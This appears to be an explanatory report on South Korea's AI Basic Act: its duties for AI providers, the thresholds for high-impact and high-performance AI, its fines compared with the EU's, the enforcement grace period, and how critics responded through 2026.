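The duties apply to "AI business operators", meaning firms that develop and provide AI and firms that offer products or services built on another company's AI. Foreign companies that serve users in South Korea count too. People who only use an AI product have no duties. Law professor Park (2026) objects in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the Act therefore misses the people who make most deepfakes.

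Article 31 requires providers of generative or high-impact AI to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI, for example in the terms of service or on the screen. It also requires providers of generative AI to label what their systems produce. While the content stays inside a service such as a chatbot, a notice or logo is enough, according to Digital Today. If users can download or share it, the provider must either add a label that people can see or hear, or combine a text or audio notice with a machine-readable mark. Deepfakes always need a label that users can clearly recognise. Shin & Kim list exceptions for AI whose use is obvious and for AI that a company uses only internally.

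Article 34 gives providers of high-impact AI further duties. They must run a risk management plan, explain the system's results and main criteria as far as is technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system, and keep records. The enforcement decree requires them to hold these records for five years. Article 33 requires each provider to check in advance whether its product is high-impact. Under Article 35, providers need only "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's basic rights, though public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

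For high-performance AI, companies must take the safety measures in Article 32 and report the results to the ministry.

Foreign providers with no address or office in South Korea must also appoint a domestic representative if they had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily Korean users in the last three months of that year. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, expected the rule to affect only a few firms, such as Google and OpenAI.

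### Did any product count as high-impact?

In January 2026 the government considered no domestic service to be high-impact AI, Jie reported. Officials thought self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above, which need no human driver under set conditions, might qualify in the future.

In CSET's translation, the Act's definition of high-impact AI in Article 2 does not require a system to be fully automated. The ministry narrowed the definition in its implementing rules, which exclude systems where a person takes part in the final decision. The hiring program in the earlier example would therefore count as high-impact only if it chose or rejected applicants without a recruiter taking part in the final decision.

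Even self-driving cars, the government's own example, may avoid most of the duties. The enforcement decree exempts them, along with digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships, from some or all of the Article 34 duties if their makers comply with the laws for those sectors.

Two sources give reason to doubt that the number of high-impact services was zero. Park's summary of the ministry's guideline includes some categories that do not seem to depend on full automation, such as certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects, and school tests and student records. Shin & Kim also gave a loan-screening service as an example of high-impact AI. The government's statement was a general assessment, so a bank's supplier could not treat it as a ruling on its own product. To get a ruling, the supplier would have to ask the ministry, which according to Mok has 30 days to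 answer and can take another 30.

The ministry also narrowed which companies have duties. Suppose a developer sells a fully automated hiring system through a reseller to a retailer, which uses it to reject an applicant. Under the EU AI Act, the developer and the retailer both have duties that protect the applicant. Under the ministry's reading of the Korean Act, as Park explains it, the developer and the reseller have duties, but the retailer is a "user" whom they must protect. Only the impact assessment is meant to protect the applicant, and the Act does not strictly require one.

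### Has any model met the high-performance criteria?

The government also believed in January that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI. This was doubtful on computation alone, because two models released in 2025 appear to have exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations in training. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10^26. The government could still have been right if the estimates were too high or if the models failed one of the other two criteria, which concern advanced technology and the scale of the risk.

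Later evidence somewhat supports the doubts about such estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. But "most" suggests that at least one Claude model reached the threshold, so some models probably now meet the computation criterion. If they are also among the most capable available, it would be hard to argue that they do not use advanced technology, and their status would depend mainly on how the ministry judges their risks.

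A bigger problem with the Korean definition is that it can exclude models that advance what AI can do. By Kaplan's figures, some Claude models that did so used fewer than 10^26 operations. Because a system must meet all three criteria, the Korean safety duties do not apply to a model below that threshold, however dangerous it may be.

### Which breaches can lead to a fine?

Article 43 allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,300) in three cases: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and disobeying a ministry order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* and the Korean law firm BKL both list these three.

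| Breach | Can the ministry fine the company directly? |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | Yes |
| Not appointing a required domestic representative | Yes |
| Not labelling AI-generated output | No, only if the company disobeys an order |
| Not managing the risks of high-impact AI | No, only if the company disobeys an order |
| Not taking safety measures for high-performance AI | No, only if the company disobeys an order |
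| Not assessing the effect of high-impact AI on basic rights | No, because the Act only asks companies to try |

News reports differed because they treated notice and labelling as one duty, or left out the direct fines. Jie wrote that the ministry could fine companies only if they ignored corrective orders, but it can also fine them directly for failing to notify users or appoint a representative. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that failing to label generative AI could bring a fine of up to 30 million won, but didn't mention that the ministry must first issue an order. For example, the ministry can immediately fine a company that launches an image generator without telling users that it runs on AI. If the company tells them but doesn't label its deepfakes, the ministry must order it to add the labels before fining it.

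Lawyers' summaries also differ. Only Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act Overview and Key Takeaways* (2026) lists refusing an inspection as a ground for a fine. Lee counted four grounds, including leaks of sensitive information by members of the AI committee. The ground for leaks probably comes from Article 42, which contains separate penalties, and it is unrelated to companies' duties.

The ministry's orders could cost a company far more than the fine. Under Article 40, officials can inspect a business, demand its records and order it to stop a breach, and Cooley reports that they can suspend a service that threatens safety. But a company that defies an order faces the same maximum fine of 30 million won, so a large firm might find it cheaper to pay than to comply.

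The maximum European fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $7 billion, about 345,000 times the Korean maximum of $20,300. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells AI training, advised readers to treat the Korean figure as "behavioral guidance, not deterrence".

But the 7 per cent ceiling applies only to banned practices, and South Korea bans none. For breaches of the European rules on transparency and high-risk AI, which are closer to the Korean duties, the ceiling is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover. The same company could face a $3 billion fine, still about 148,000 times the Korean maximum.

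### What the grace period suspends

In April 2025, before the ministry announced the grace period, National Assembly member Hwang Jeonga introduced a bill to postpone enforcement of the duties themselves for three years, but it failed to win support in the science committee. The National Human Rights Commission also urged caution about any postponement. The ministry kept the start date but promised, when it released its draft decree in November 2025, not to impose fines for at least a year.

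By January 2026 the promised grace period covered investigations as well as fines, and Shin & Kim's summary also lists corrective orders. Most fines require an earlier order, which follows an investigation. Officials told Jie they might extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

The ministry kept an exception for serious cases, saying it would still investigate if AI caused deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today's report also lists "national damage". The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, treats the exception as covering fines too. The ministry could therefore investigate immediately if a self-driving bus killed a passenger, but it probably would not investigate a company whose only offence was leaving a label off a cartoon.

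### Is a law in force if nobody is fined?

The Act's duties still legally apply during the grace period. They come from the Act and its decree, and the grace period is a decision by the ministry about how to use its powers. It does not permit companies to leave out notices or labels. The exception for serious cases also shows that the ministry still had the power to investigate. If the Assembly had passed Hwang's bill, the delayed duties would not have applied at all.

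Critics were more concerned with whether the law would change what companies did. In Yoo's MLex article *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* (2026), they warned that the Act might become symbolic. Yoo pointed to deferred penalties, planned revisions, regulators still building capacity, and rules that arrived too late for companies to prepare.

The complaint about late rules is only partly fair. The ministry issued the final decree on 21 January and the final guidelines at about the same time, so companies had almost no time to read them. But it had published drafts in September 2025 and taken comments on a revised decree from 12 November to 22 December, so companies could see the general outline months ahead. The point about penalties is stronger. A duty with no penalty may still influence firms that care about their reputation or want government contracts, but it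 gives careless firms little reason to comply.

### Too strict or too weak?

Startups complained mainly about uncertainty and cost. In a Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI companies, only two (2 per cent) said they were preparing a plan to comply. Another 48.5 per cent did not know the details of the law and were unprepared, and 48.5 per cent knew about it but were not responding adequately, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* The alliance carried out the survey before the final rules came out, so it is weak evidence of how many companies complied later.

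One startup employee said they had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to review. Jung Jooyeon of the Startup Alliance said that some companies were treating their technology as high-impact from the start, to avoid building a product that might later fail because of the Act. In The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World’s First AI Framework Act*, Jung Jieun, who heads the company KODIT, said that it was unclear how much AI involvement made a work AI-generated, and that providers should not be responsible when users remove watermarks.

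The ministry responded by setting up a help desk staffed by experts who had worked on the rules. It promised confidential advice and allowed anonymous questions, which partly addresses startups' fear of handing over internal documents. Hwang, who had proposed the delay, told startups that the government was trying to keep regulation to the minimum necessary, and promised improvements after the law took effect. These measures do not remove the uncertainty about the definition of high-impact AI. Choi, the law professor quoted earlier, told Financial News (2026) that "what is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation", and gave that definition as the main example.

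Civil society groups thought the Act too weak. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, complained that the Act "includes no prohibitions whatsoever", while the European Union bans some uses of facial recognition and emotion recognition. Lee gave the example of xAI's Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images. The Act would require a label on such an image but would not help the person in it.

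The best reply is that other Korean laws cover some of these harms. Lee notes that making sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them is punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of about 50 million won, and that South Korea bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote. This is a good answer for deepfakes, but it does not help the job applicant in Park's example, where the Act, as the ministry reads it, protects the employer instead.

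Mok objected to regulating early at all, arguing that a country that regulates first cannot learn from others' mistakes. His example was a 2009 rule that made South Korean websites check users' real names. Hackers stole many of the resulting databases in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the real-name rule itself created the databases that were stolen, while the AI Basic Act mostly requires notices, labels and plans. South Korea also had a European model to follow, and Park describes the Act as a less strict version of it. But Mok is right that nobody had yet seen the European rules for high-risk AI in operation.

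The ministry defended the Act as the minimum needed to start. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister, told reporters, "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," and said the country needed a foundation for further discussion. That is a reasonable defence of modest duties and a lenient first year. It is a weaker defence of the low maximum fine, which will still apply after the grace period unless the Assembly changes it.

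### What has happened since January 2026

Edaily reported that the delayed provisions on procurement and support took effect on 21 July 2026. These provisions did not make the law stricter. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's edition (2026), all the articles added since the Act was first published are in the chapter on developing the industry. Companies were still asking for clearer criteria for high-impact AI.

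Larger changes may follow. In an action plan completed in February, the presidential AI strategy committee told the ministry to amend the Act, including its confused division of duties between developers and the businesses that use their systems. Park, who reports this, is not a neutral observer, because he led the drafting of a proposal the committee drew on.

In October, Sim Jae-min's *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (2026), a report for the news agency Newspim, still described the first year as one of guidance rather than punishment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised this approach as an example for other countries, though as a large technology provider it has an interest in light enforcement. The report suggests that the ministry had probably not fined anyone by then, but it could have been investigating a serious case.

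In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, said it was still unclear which companies had which duties, according to ZDNet Korea. Kang also warned that there were too few procedures for deciding who is liable and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

The grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027. In July, Lee treated a further extension as undecided and argued against it. Lee proposed that the ministry introduce penalties in stages and that South Korea raise the maximum fine.
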